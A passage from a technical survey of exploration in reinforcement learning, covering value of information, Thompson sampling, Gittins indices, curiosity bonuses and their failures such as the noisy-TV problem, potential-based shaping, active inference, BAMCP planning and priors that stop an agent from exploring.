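The simplest way to use the value of information is to look one step ahead, counting only how much an action would improve the next choice. In the lever example, this rule never tries B, because pulling it improves the next choice by 0.09 but gives up 0.19 in expected reward. Multiplying the 0.09 by the number of pulls left would fix this here, but only because one pull of B reveals everything.

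A one-step rule for valuing information fails when the agent needs several pieces of evidence before it changes its mind. A single reading from the meter that was right 75% of the time was worth nothing. But two green lights in a row, if the meter's errors are independent, raise the probability that B is good to 0.79, and B is then worth about 0.76. Suppose the agent has one pull to make and each reading costs 0.02. It can take one reading, and take another only if the first is green. On average, this plan improves the pull by 0.033 and costs 0.028, so it is just worth doing. An agent using the one-step rule never takes the first reading, because the rule gives it a value of zero. A Bayes-adaptive planner takes it because its plan accounts for the possible second reading.

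Wang and colleagues describe another rule that adds to each action's estimated value the gain the agent could expect from learning the action's true value exactly. This can make the agent try something that a one-step rule would ignore. But the rule assumes that a single try would reveal the true value, so it gives an upper limit on what the agent could gain for its next choice. The same assumption would value one reading of the 75% meter at 0.09.

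In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent draws one model of the world at random, according to its current beliefs, and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. In the lever example, it draws "B is good" 30% of the time and pulls B, and otherwise it pulls A. The agent needs no lookahead over beliefs, and it keeps exploring as long as it is unsure. Wang and colleagues call the method elegant and effective, and say that it often does better than modern proposals.

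With a long horizon, the rule loses very little at the levers. On average it pulls A a little over twice before it first tries B, and each of those pulls loses 0.09, so the total loss is about 0.21 whether the agent has a hundred pulls or a million. The rule does worse when few pulls remain, because it ignores how many are left. On the last pull it still tries B 30% of the time, although the agent can no longer use what it learns. Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that the rule tended to explore too much.

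Thompson sampling also can't choose an action whose only use is to provide information. For example, an agent might face a hundred levers, only one of which pays, and a button that pays nothing but lights up the right lever. Each model the agent samples specifies which lever pays, so pressing the button is never the best action under that model. The agent instead tries the levers one by one and needs about fifty pulls on average. A planner that accounts for its own future learning presses the button first and then pulls the right lever.

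### Bellman, Gittins and Duff

*VariBAD* traces the idea of planning over one's own knowledge to a 1956 paper by Bellman. Bellman and Kalaba's 1959 report, *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, deals with decision-making devices that may gain information about an uncertain process while controlling it. Duff and Barto explain that Bellman and Kalaba paired the physical state with an "information pattern" that summarises the past, a pair that became known as a hyperstate. In Duff and Barto's view, this settled the conflict between exploring and exploiting in principle, at least for anyone willing to start from a prior. But the solution is hard to compute because the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the horizon, which Bellman called "the problem of the expanding grid".

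The statistician John Gittins found an important class of problems that avoids this growth. An agent has several independent options, uses one at a time, and the options it isn't using stay exactly as they were. Rows of levers fit this description. Gittins showed that the agent can give each option a number, now called its Gittins index, without looking at the others, and that always using the option with the highest index is optimal when the horizon is infinite and discounted. The index is the best rate of reward the option can offer if the agent may stop using it whenever it likes:

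index = max over stopping rules of E[ discounted reward until stopping ] / E[ discounted time until stopping ]

The best stopping rule for lever B is to pull it once, continue forever if it pays 0.9, and stop if it pays 0.2. With γ at 0.95, the expected discounted reward is 0.41 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 19 = 5.54, where 19 is the discounted number of pulls after the first. The expected discounted time is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so the index is 5.54 / 6.7, or about 0.83. An untried B is therefore as attractive as a lever certain to pay 0.83, although its average payment is only 0.41. The extra 0.42 comes entirely from the agent's freedom to stop. It works much like an exploration bonus, except that the agent calculates it from the payments and it disappears when there is nothing useful left to learn. The index of A is 0.6, so the agent tries B.

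With fifty levers, the agent needs fifty separate calculations instead of one enormous calculation over every combination of beliefs. But the method fails for most other problems, because using one option usually changes the others. When the hospital robot goes through a door, for example, a different set of doors comes within reach. Duff and Barto tried to extend the index by treating each action in a given state as a lever, with one "pull" lasting until the agent returned to that state. They described the algorithm but had no experimental results yet.

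In his doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning*, Duff (2002) kept the full Bayesian problem and approximated its solution. He defined optimal learning as the behaviour that maximises expected total reward over an agent's whole time in an uncertain world, so mistakes made while learning count against it. His programs simulated many possible futures and used compact formulas with adjustable parameters in place of the enormous table of hyperstates. He reported that the resulting policies outperformed simple heuristics. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the thesis as the source of the Bayes-adaptive model in the form researchers now use.

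## Curiosity as a reward and where it misleads

Exact Bayes-adaptive planning takes too much computation for most problems, so many designers pay the agent to explore instead. They add a bonus to the task reward, and the agent maximises

total reward = task reward + η × bonus

where η sets how much the bonus counts. A designer can also shrink η as training goes on, as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) note in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent with a bonus doesn't have to predict its own learning. It picks the action with the highest total reward, and the bonus takes it to unfamiliar places.

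### A bonus for the untried lever

Suppose the agent at the two levers looks only one pull ahead and gets a bonus b for pulling a lever it has never tried. It knows lever A, so A is worth 0.6 to it and B is worth 0.41 + b. It tries B whenever b is above 0.19.

With b at 0.25, the agent correctly tries B when it has a thousand pulls left, but it also tries B on its last pull, which loses 0.19 of real payment on average. With b at 0.15, it makes no mistake on the last pull, but it never tries B even with a thousand pulls left, at an expected loss of about 90. No fixed bonus is right in both cases, because the best choice depends on how many pulls remain.

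A bonus of 0.09 × (N − 1), where N is the number of pulls left, always makes the agent choose as the Bayes-adaptive planner would, because trying B raises the expected payment of each later pull by 0.09. The bonus is 0.18 with three pulls left and 0.27 with four. But to find the 0.09, the designer has to work out what the agent will do after each possible result, which is the calculation the bonus was supposed to replace. The bonus also has to scale with the payments. If every payment is a hundred times larger, b has to exceed 19, and a bonus of 0.25 has no effect.

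### What the main rewards pay for

Researchers have tried many bonuses, and most belong to one of five families.

| Bonus | Formula | Highest for |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1 / √N(s, a) | actions the agent has seldom taken in that state |
| Prediction error | ‖ predicted next state − actual next state ‖ | results that the agent's model got badly wrong |
| Learning progress | error before − error after | experiences that most improve the model's predictions |
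| Information gain | KL( new beliefs ‖ old beliefs ) | results that most change the agent's beliefs |
| Empowerment | max I( action ; next state ) | states where the agent's actions most determine what happens next |

N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The maximum is over the ways the agent could choose its actions.

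The hospital robot would behave differently under each of these rewards. A count bonus rewards it for opening a linen cupboard for the first time, even if nothing inside is interesting. Prediction error rewards it for watching a visitor pace unpredictably. Learning progress rewards it for riding the lift until its estimate of the waiting time stops improving. Empowerment rewards control rather than knowledge. A robot at a crossing of four corridors that can reliably take any of them has 2 bits of empowerment. On a wet floor where its wheels slip at random, it has almost none.

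Information gain is the easiest to calculate for the levers. The first pull of B reveals which kind of lever it is, which provides 0.88 bits of information on average. Pulling A, or pulling B a second time, provides none. An information bonus has the same fault as the fixed bonus b, because the first pull of B gives 0.88 bits whether one pull remains or a thousand.

Counting visits works in small problems but fails in a video game, where almost every screen is new and the count is nearly always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model to estimate how likely each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability ρ, and gives it ρ′ after seeing it once more, then

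pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more look at a screen raises its probability from 0.010 to 0.020, the pseudo-count is 0.98, as though the agent had seen the screen about once before. If the probability rises only to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10. Bellemare and colleagues also linked counts to information gain by proving that, for a broad class of such models, the information gained from a screen is at most 1 divided by its pseudo-count.

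### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test for these bonuses is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps, collecting keys and opening doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, the DeepMind program that learned many Atari games from the screen, scored 0 after 200 million frames. DQN explored by occasionally taking a random action (ε-greedy), which seldom gets a player out of the first room.

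Bellemare and colleagues added a pseudo-count bonus to a version of DQN. Their agent learned to travel through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points after 100 million. Two years later, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND, which measures novelty differently. RND trains one neural network to copy the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed, on every screen the agent sees. The trained network copies badly on screens unlike those it has trained on, so its error can serve as a novelty bonus.

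After nearly two billion frames, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm with no bonus averaged 2,497, and an average human player scores 4,753. With a different bonus, which rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, the agent averaged only 400. RND made little difference on Solaris, and on Pitfall! none of the three agents found any positive reward.

An agent with the RND bonus and no access to the game's score still found more than half the rooms. It collected keys because it could reach new rooms only by opening doors. This is good evidence that a curiosity reward can produce useful skills where the task reward gives almost no guidance.

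The RND bonus also had limits in this game. To finish the first level, the player has to pass two locked doors at the end, and there are only four keys for six doors. The player must therefore leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small, and their agent saved enough of them only by luck. They also noticed that once the agent had collected all the reward it knew how to get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that these moments still counted as novel because the agent had rarely survived them.

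Later work made it less clear how much the bonuses contributed. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm and changed nothing else. The newer bonuses did not improve significantly on the older ones on Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. On games that need little exploration, agents with a bonus sometimes did worse than agents using ε-greedy. Some of the earlier progress probably came from better learning algorithms and longer training.

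The largest jump came from Go-Explore, a program that returns to a promising earlier state and explores from there. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports an average score of 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. For this result, the designers specified which features of the game mattered, such as the room number and the keys, so the score isn't comparable with RND's.

By 2026, researchers were keeping the novelty measure but no longer training the final policy to maximise it. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of the game with random actions. They regularly replace copies that died with clones of the highest-scoring copy, breaking ties by RND error, and then train a policy on the successful routes. They report the best results so far on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, using about a tenth of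 the experience that bonus-trained agents need. The method requires resetting the game to an earlier state, which a robot in a hospital can't do with its surroundings.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that uses a curiosity-like reward to practise skills such as travelling between parts of the game that are hard to reach from each other. A separate network decides when to use each skill and learns only from the game's score. On ten of the hardest Atari games, Wayfarer outperforms the other agents that learn from a single stream of experience.

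None of these programs plans over its own beliefs. Their scores show what helps an agent that learns from trial and error, but are weaker evidence about what a planner needs.

### The noisy television

The prediction-error agent scored so badly on Montezuma's Revenge because it got stuck moving back and forth between two rooms. Burda and colleagues ran the game with "sticky actions", so the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. When the agent stood at the edge of a room, it couldn't know whether its next step would take it across. Its prediction there was often wrong however much it practised, so it kept earning the bonus.

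In the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors will keep watching a television that shows static, because nobody can predict static. The same happens with a fair coin. The best prediction is a probability of one half, which is off by one half on every flip, so the agent gets as much reward for the thousandth flip as for the first. A Bayes-adaptive planner would ignore the coin unless the result mattered to one of its choices.

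*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably if the experiment ran long enough. So the television may only delay an agent, at least when the task reward is large enough to compete with the bonus.

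The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for prediction errors in 1991, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how the noisy-TV problem appeared almost at once. The first remedy was to reward learning progress, meaning errors that shrink over time. Another was to measure errors only on the parts of the scene that the agent can affect, so that it ignores a television it can't control. This fails if the agent has a remote control, because pressing the button changes the screen without making it predictable.

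Caron and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, which more data can't remove. Prediction error mixes the two, while information gain measures only epistemic uncertainty. They prove that an information-gain bonus shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain how its environment works, so the bonus eventually stops distorting the task.

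That proof assumes that the agent calculates information gain well, and in practice, results depend heavily on which reward is used and how it is approximated. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a grid world in which half the cells always show the same pattern and the other half show fresh random pixels on each visit. With the worse of two curiosity rewards that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the model's final error in predicting the learnable half was about 7.1, as large as the error that pure noise leaves. With the better one, it was about 2.9. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that a reward based on learning progress copes with noise and gets an agent scoring on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

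Information can also be dangerous to collect. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put agents in a small world with walls, slippery ice and lava that kills on contact. The agent with an information-gain reward discovered the most, but it often died because it kept trying to learn to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The agent with an empowerment reward stayed where it started and never died. An agent with the sum of the two rewards made more discoveries per death than the other agents. The agents had no task reward during the test, so only the empowerment reward discouraged dying. A planner that expected no reward after its death would have treated dying in the lava as a loss even without the empowerment reward.

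### The alarm

A reward that copes with random noise can still lead an agent away from the most informative action. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows this with a simple machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. In play mode, the agent never gets that answer, but the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and colours, following a partly random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

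Inspecting gives strictly more information than playing. An agent that inspected can simulate a record of a play session by using the known rule and coin flips for the display and copying what it heard from the alarm. These simulated records have exactly the same probabilities as real ones. An agent that played can't simulate an inspection, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may ring later or never, and any method of guessing between these two cases will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

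Viteri and colleagues then worked out what an agent would do if it maximised each reward perfectly. Several rewards make it choose to play:

- With a pseudo-count bonus, every best policy plays if the agent adds up its reward over 64 steps or more, because the live display keeps showing labels that the dark one doesn't.
- With a reward for surprising observations, every best policy plays at every discount factor below 1. The agent knows the display's rule perfectly and still earns reward for each random colour.
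- With empowerment, every best policy plays because pressing a button determines the digit. The agent gains influence over a display that has nothing to teach it.

Information gain and the Brier reward, which adds up the squared changes in the agent's probabilities, both do better. With either, the agent inspects whenever it discounts later rewards or has a finite horizon. An agent that adds up its information forever without discounting gets no reason from the reward to prefer inspection. With the paper's prior, it starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and expects to gain exactly 2 bits in total whether it inspects or just listens.

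Two more rewards measure how far the agent's beliefs move at each step. They favour inspection here but fail in a second example, where sixteen worlds are equally likely. The first option reveals all four unknown bits at once. The second reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the first option earns 1.875, while the second earns 1 for each bit, for a total of 3. The agent therefore chooses the second option, even though it provides less information, because the reward adds up the changes from all three steps. Information gain ranks the options correctly, giving 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

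The paper also proves conditions under which such rewards work. If there are finitely many possible worlds, the prior gives each a positive probability, and the agent adds up its information gain without discounting, then any policy that gathers strictly more evidence earns a strictly higher total. The same holds for the Brier reward and a family of similar measures. With infinitely many worlds, the result needs further conditions, and the alarm example violates one of them. As the alarm's delay grows, the possible worlds approach one in which inspection indicates that the alarm will ring, but it never does, and the prior doesn't include that world.

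Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always rewards better exploration, but they prove that no program can compute it in general. Tests on small problems gave mixed results, and the team claims no general advantage for the score. They analyse perfect maximisers, so their results don't show how often a real learning program would fall into these traps. They state that AI systems contributed to the proofs throughout, and they take responsibility for the proofs.

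Their standard for good exploration doesn't depend on whether the information is useful. A Bayes-adaptive planner whose only reward is for the task has reason to inspect only if the result could improve a later choice. The alarm therefore shows that some curiosity rewards fail even at making an agent learn as much as possible, which is a different aim from earning the most reward.

### Bonuses that approximate the best plan

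A bonus can also replace the full calculation with one that needs less computation. J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proposed such a bonus in 2009, in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*. Their agent keeps its beliefs as counts and plans as though the average world implied by those counts were certain. It adds only a bonus of β / (1 + n) for each action, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, including the imaginary tries that represent its prior. The bonus fades as n grows, leaving ordinary planning.

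They proved that, with high probability, this agent does nearly as well as a Bayes-optimal agent on all but a limited number of steps. The limit grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the horizon, whereas the exact calculation grows exponentially. The guarantee is loose for small problems. In the proof, β grows with the square of the horizon, and an agent with only three pulls at the levers could make mistakes on all three without violating the theorem.

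The 1 / n bonus fades faster than the 1 / √n bonus of the count-based methods, and Kolter and Ng showed that no agent with a bonus that fades as fast as 1 / n is guaranteed to behave nearly optimally in the world it is actually in. Bellemare and colleagues take this as an argument for the slower bonus, since their theorem implies that a bonus for immediate information gain fades at least as fast as 1 / n and so makes agents explore too little. But a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't always find the best policy for its world either. The two bonuses serve different goals, and the slower one protects the agent against a bad prior by making it explore more than its prior justifies.

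### Bonuses that cancel out

Another approach is to design the bonus so that it can guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. The method, called potential-based shaping, goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. They gave every state a score φ, called its potential, and paid the agent for changes in potential. Lidayan and colleagues extended this to everything the agent has observed, so that a history can have a high potential because it contains useful information. The bonus for moving from history h to history h′ is

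bonus = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

Adding up the discounted bonuses over time shows why they can't change the best behaviour:

[γφ(h₁) − φ(h₀)] + γ[γφ(h₂) − φ(h₁)] + γ²[γφ(h₃) − φ(h₂)] + … = −φ(h₀)

Every potential except that of the initial history appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The initial potential is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest task reward still has the highest total.

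In the lever example, let the potential be 0 until the agent has tried B and 1 afterwards, with γ at 0.95. The agent gets a bonus of 0.95 for its first pull of B. On each later pull, whichever lever it chooses, it gets 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. The discounted total of these penalties is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, which cancels the bonus, whereas the agent would keep an ordinary bonus.

A perfect planner would foresee the deductions, so this bonus would make no difference to it. The bonus helps only an agent that doesn't look far ahead, and it can still mislead such an agent. For example, if the chance that B is good is only 0.01, the planner doesn't try B at this discount factor, but an agent that looks one pull ahead values B at 0.207 + 0.95 and tries it. Lidayan and colleagues' theorem covers the best long-run policy and doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid mistakes before finding that policy. They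 also prove that any bonus without this form will make the wrong behaviour optimal in some problem.

In their first experiment, Lidayan and colleagues gave an agent ten pulls on two levers, which gave rewards with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, in random order. An outer program trained the agent over many such games, and early on it produced agents that explored too much. Setting the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever gave a reward first helped the outer program learn sooner to stay with a lever that had given a reward, and it still arrived at the best strategy. When the researchers gave the agent the same number directly as a reward, it never reached the best strategy, because it kept pulling a bad lever that had happened to give a reward first.

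In the second experiment, only one of a hundred levers gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers and then settled on the right one. When it received a bonus for varied behaviour instead, the agent found the right lever but kept leaving it to collect the bonus.

The third experiment used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Rewarding the car for its distance from the bottom made it avoid the goal, since it could collect more reward by staying on the slopes. Rewarding it for improving on its greatest distance so far helped it reach the goal sooner. The guarantee here came from a second theorem, which covers potentials that never fall and have an upper limit. Such a potential eventually almost stops rising, leaving the agent nearly nothing to exploit.

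Lidayan and colleagues also suggest a curiosity reward that would resist the noisy TV. Part of it rewards improvements in the best accuracy the agent's model has reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching static can't raise that accuracy for long. The experiments are small, however, and in the first and third the designers built the potential from their knowledge of what a good strategy looked like, which they would have less of for an unfamiliar task.

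### Active inference

In one theory, a term for information is part of the agent's goal from the beginning. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues as an account of the brain, describes an agent that acts to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In its most common form,

G = − E[ log P(o) ] − E[ KL( beliefs after o ‖ beliefs before o ) ]

Here o is what the agent will observe, and P(o) is high for the observations it prefers. The first term acts as a task reward, and the second is expected information gain. Since the agent minimises G, it seeks both.

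In this theory, the strength of the agent's preferences determines how much payment counts relative to information gain. Suppose the agent at the levers has one pull left, and log P(o) equals the payment plus a constant. The information gain from B is 0.88 bits, or 0.61 nats, the unit used in the formula. B therefore scores 0.41 for expected payment plus 0.61 for information gain, a total of 1.02, against 0.6 for A. The agent pulls B on its last turn, as would any agent with a large enough curiosity reward. If its preferences were a hundred times stronger, A would score 60 against about 41.6 for B, and the agent would pull A.

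Supporters of active inference argue that curiosity follows from a more basic principle, so they don't regard the information term as an added bonus. They say that an agent that survives must keep its free energy low, where free energy measures how badly its model fits what it observes. Such an agent should expect to keep it low in the future, and so should choose actions with low expected free energy.

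Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley disputed this step in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, first circulated in 2020. They extended the ordinary free energy formula to future observations in what they considered the most natural way. The information term then appears with the opposite sign, so the agent avoids learning. The only difference is that their formula uses the beliefs the agent will hold after the observation, while Friston's uses the beliefs it holds before. Subtracting expected information gain from their formula gives Friston's exactly.

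"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2021) concludes that exploration does not follow from minimising free energy in the future. It proposes a different objective, the gap between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants, which also contains an information term. Friston and colleagues have offered other derivations, which assume that the agent's behaviour settles into a stable pattern that matches its preferences. The disagreement is over which starting assumption is natural, not over the algebra, and that assumption introduces the information term.

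## Can a planner judge the value of information well enough?

Anyone who thinks that a capable planner needs no curiosity drive is relying on four claims:

1. Information that can improve a later choice has positive value to a planner.
2. The planner can estimate that value.
3. A planner that acts on its estimates will explore enough.
4. An agent can become that capable without having had a curiosity drive on the way.

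Good's theorem supports the claim about positive value if its assumptions hold. Whether an agent can become a capable planner without a curiosity drive is a question about training. The other two claims are about an agent that can already plan, and a designer who leaves out the drive has to rely on both.

### The size of the calculation

Estimating the value of information is easy with the two levers, because one pull of B reveals everything. It is harder for the hospital robot. If the robot has four possible moves at each step, and each move can turn out in five ways, it has 20 possible futures to consider one step ahead. Ten steps ahead, which might only get it to the end of the corridor, there are about ten trillion. In each future the robot also has to work out what it would then believe, which takes a lot of computing for all but the simplest priors.

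*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced BAMCP, a program that examines only a sample of these futures. Before each real action, it runs as many simulations as it has time for:

1. It draws one possible world at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. It plays through an imagined sequence of actions in that world. At each point it has reached before, it takes the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the action's average result so far, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times it took the action there, and c is a constant.
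3. When it reaches a new point, it finishes the sequence with a simple rule and adds up the discounted rewards.
4. It uses the total to update the averages of the actions it took on the way.

When the time is up, it takes the action with the highest average in the real world.

With the two levers, B is the good kind in 30% of BAMCP's simulations. The simulated agent doesn't know which kind it has drawn, but if it pulls B and gets 0.9, it reaches a point that only simulations with a good B can reach. B has the higher average there, so the agent keeps pulling it. After a reward of 0.2, A has the higher average. Because the results separate the possible worlds, the program never has to update its beliefs during a simulation. With enough simulations, BAMCP would also press the button that lights up the right lever, which Thompson sampling never does.

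Like a count bonus, the square-root term in step 2 favours actions that the program has seldom tried. But it affects only the simulations, where a bad choice wastes a little computing time but loses no reward. The term isn't part of the reward function, and the program ignores it when choosing a real action.

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with other methods, choosing the best settings for each method on each problem. The table shows the average total reward in a ten-by-ten grid with one rewarding square, and in a maze of 264 states where the agent collects flags.

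| Method | Grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 32.7 | 965 |
| SBOSS, which plans in an optimistic mixture of sampled worlds | 21.8 | 671 |
| BFS3, another search over future beliefs | 10.4 | 241 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 10.0 | 185 |

On a simpler problem with nine states, the bonus did almost as well as BAMCP, scoring 386 to BAMCP's 387.6. But the bonus needed a different size for each problem, and extra planning time improved BAMCP but not the bonus. In the maze, the method that came closest estimates the value of perfect information for each action. It scored 818, but that result came from an earlier paper with no record of planning time. BAMCP has also done well in later comparisons, according to *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018).

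A harder test used a grid with no edges, where every row and column had its own hidden tendency to contain rewards. The planner had to work out from each square what to expect in others. BAMCP did well even with limited planning time. It earned less when the researchers gave it a prior that confused the rows with the columns, because good estimates need a good prior as well as a good search.

BAMCP is guaranteed to find the Bayes-optimal action only in the limit of infinitely many simulations. It is slow to choose correctly between two options of nearly equal value, but picking the worse one loses little reward. In one example, the better option was worth 10.088 and the other 10.084. Mistakes can lose much more reward when the best plan begins with a long run of poor rewards, because the search can leave that plan largely unexplored for a long time. Some of the most useful learning follows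 this pattern, such as years of study before a career, so a planner of this kind could undervalue it.

### The odd patch of dirt

All these methods assume that the agent can list the possible worlds and work out what it would do in each. But sometimes it cannot imagine what use a piece of information might have. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who notices an odd-looking patch of dirt and has no reason to think it matters. A curious person might dig there anyway and find buried treasure, while a planner that could not think of a benefit would walk past.

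They reply that people have instincts about which oddities are worth a look. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes a person very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and waking up with their hand still attached doesn't make them curious at all. Evolution shaped these instincts according to what proved useful. Another kind of mind could study past cases, form the general concept of information that turns out to be useful for unforeseen reasons, and adopt a policy, such as always investigating squawks but investigating patches of dirt only when looking takes little effort.

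This works because an agent can estimate the value of a look without knowing what it will find:

value of a look = (chance that looking at this kind of oddity proves useful) × (average benefit when it does) − (cost of looking)

Suppose the hospital robot has stopped at 200 stains on the floor, and two were leaks that would later have delayed it by an hour each. Stopping therefore saved an average of 36 seconds per stain (120 minutes divided by 200). The robot should look at the next stain if that takes less than 36 seconds, even though nothing about this stain suggests a leak.

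The estimate is much less reliable when the benefits are rare and large. If one patch of dirt in 10,000 hides treasure worth $50,000, digging up a patch is worth $5 on average. An agent that has dug up 200 patches has a 98% chance of having found nothing, in which case an estimate based only on its own record would be zero. It needs either a prior that allows for finds it has never made or the records of many other agents. It also has to decide which cases to group together, since a narrow group may contain too few cases to learn from and a broad one may mix cases with very different values.

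This learned policy differs from a drive built into the reward function. If the robot's last shift ends in a minute, or if a plumber checked every stain this morning, the estimated value of a look falls to zero and the robot drives on. A robot with a permanent curiosity reward for stains would still stop. The distinction is less clear if the robot turns its policy into a habit and no longer works out the benefit each time. It might then stop on its last shift too, although enough useless looks in a row should still change the habit. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They expect a superintelligence to prefer calculating the value of information because that wastes less effort, and they think that even one with a curiosity drive might choose to replace it.

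The reply depends on past cases in which somebody investigated something for no particular reason. A planner that learns from human history would be using the results of human curiosity. That may be a good way to build one, but an agent without a curiosity drive can get much of its judgement from agents that had one. Yudkowsky and Soares do answer the claim that calculation must ignore any information whose use is unforeseen, but they offer no test of how accurate a planner's estimates would be.

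### Perfect planners that never learn the truth

Even a planner with perfect estimates can miss the better lever, as the planner with only three pulls could. It explores only as much as its expected reward justifies, but a designer may want to be sure that it will eventually find the best action.

The economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated each possible price as a lever on a slot machine. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy is not, in general, certain to eventually learn the demand.

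A seller can charge 0.5, which every customer will pay, or 1, which an unknown share of customers will accept. He begins by thinking every share equally likely, and his discount factor is 0.95. Guez and colleagues used the same numbers to test BAMCP, and they report which records make the uncertain option worth another try. The seller should give up on the higher price if refusals exceed sales by two before he has made five sales, as happens when the first two customers refuse. Once he goes back to 0.5, every customer buys, so he learns nothing more about the higher price and has no reason to try it again.

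If 60% of customers would pay 1, the higher price earns 0.1 more per customer, but the seller has about a 34% chance of abandoning it forever before his fifth sale. This figure comes from adding up the probabilities of the customer sequences that make him stop early. If 90% would pay, the chance is only about 1.2%. In both cases he is right to stop, because further tests would cost more than he should expect to gain from them, given his prior and his discount factor.

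This happens because the seller discounts the future. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, note that a discounting agent with independent options always has some chance of rationally settling for one that is not the best. Without discounting, the rule based on Gittins's index leads to complete learning, a result that *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) credits to a 1981 paper by Kelly. A long horizon can therefore produce much of the exploration people expect from a curiosity drive. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it in. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one forever.

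A seller can also stop learning while he is still quite uncertain, because the action he prefers reveals nothing. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the share of customers who buy at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give one half, so he can't learn which is right, however many customers he observes. If he gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 and cares only about the next sale, his best price is 1. He will charge it every time and earn 0.5 per customer. If he knew the right formula, he could earn 0.544 under the first or 0.533 under the second. Harrison and colleagues show that this can happen to sellers who ignore the benefit of learning. They add that the economist Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that prices can settle at such a point even under the optimal policy, if the seller discounts future earnings.

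The remedy needs no curiosity reward. A seller who must avoid prices that reveal nothing learns the truth exponentially fast. Two modified versions of the short-sighted policy earn at most a fixed amount less than a seller who knew the truth from the start, however many customers arrive. This relies on someone knowing which prices are uninformative, which is easy with two candidate demand formulas and much harder in an open-ended world.

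### Priors that never get tested

A planner with a bad prior can misjudge the value of information. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, is a Bayes-adaptive planner whose prior covers every environment a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the prior does too. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a bad choice of language can stop AIXI exploring, even though its prior rules out no computable environment.

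The dogmatic prior favours some fixed policy, such as always pulling lever A, and gives a high probability to a "hell" environment. While the agent follows the policy, hell behaves exactly as an ordinary prior would predict. After any other action, the reward is zero forever. Nothing the agent sees while following the policy can count against hell, so the probability of hell never falls.

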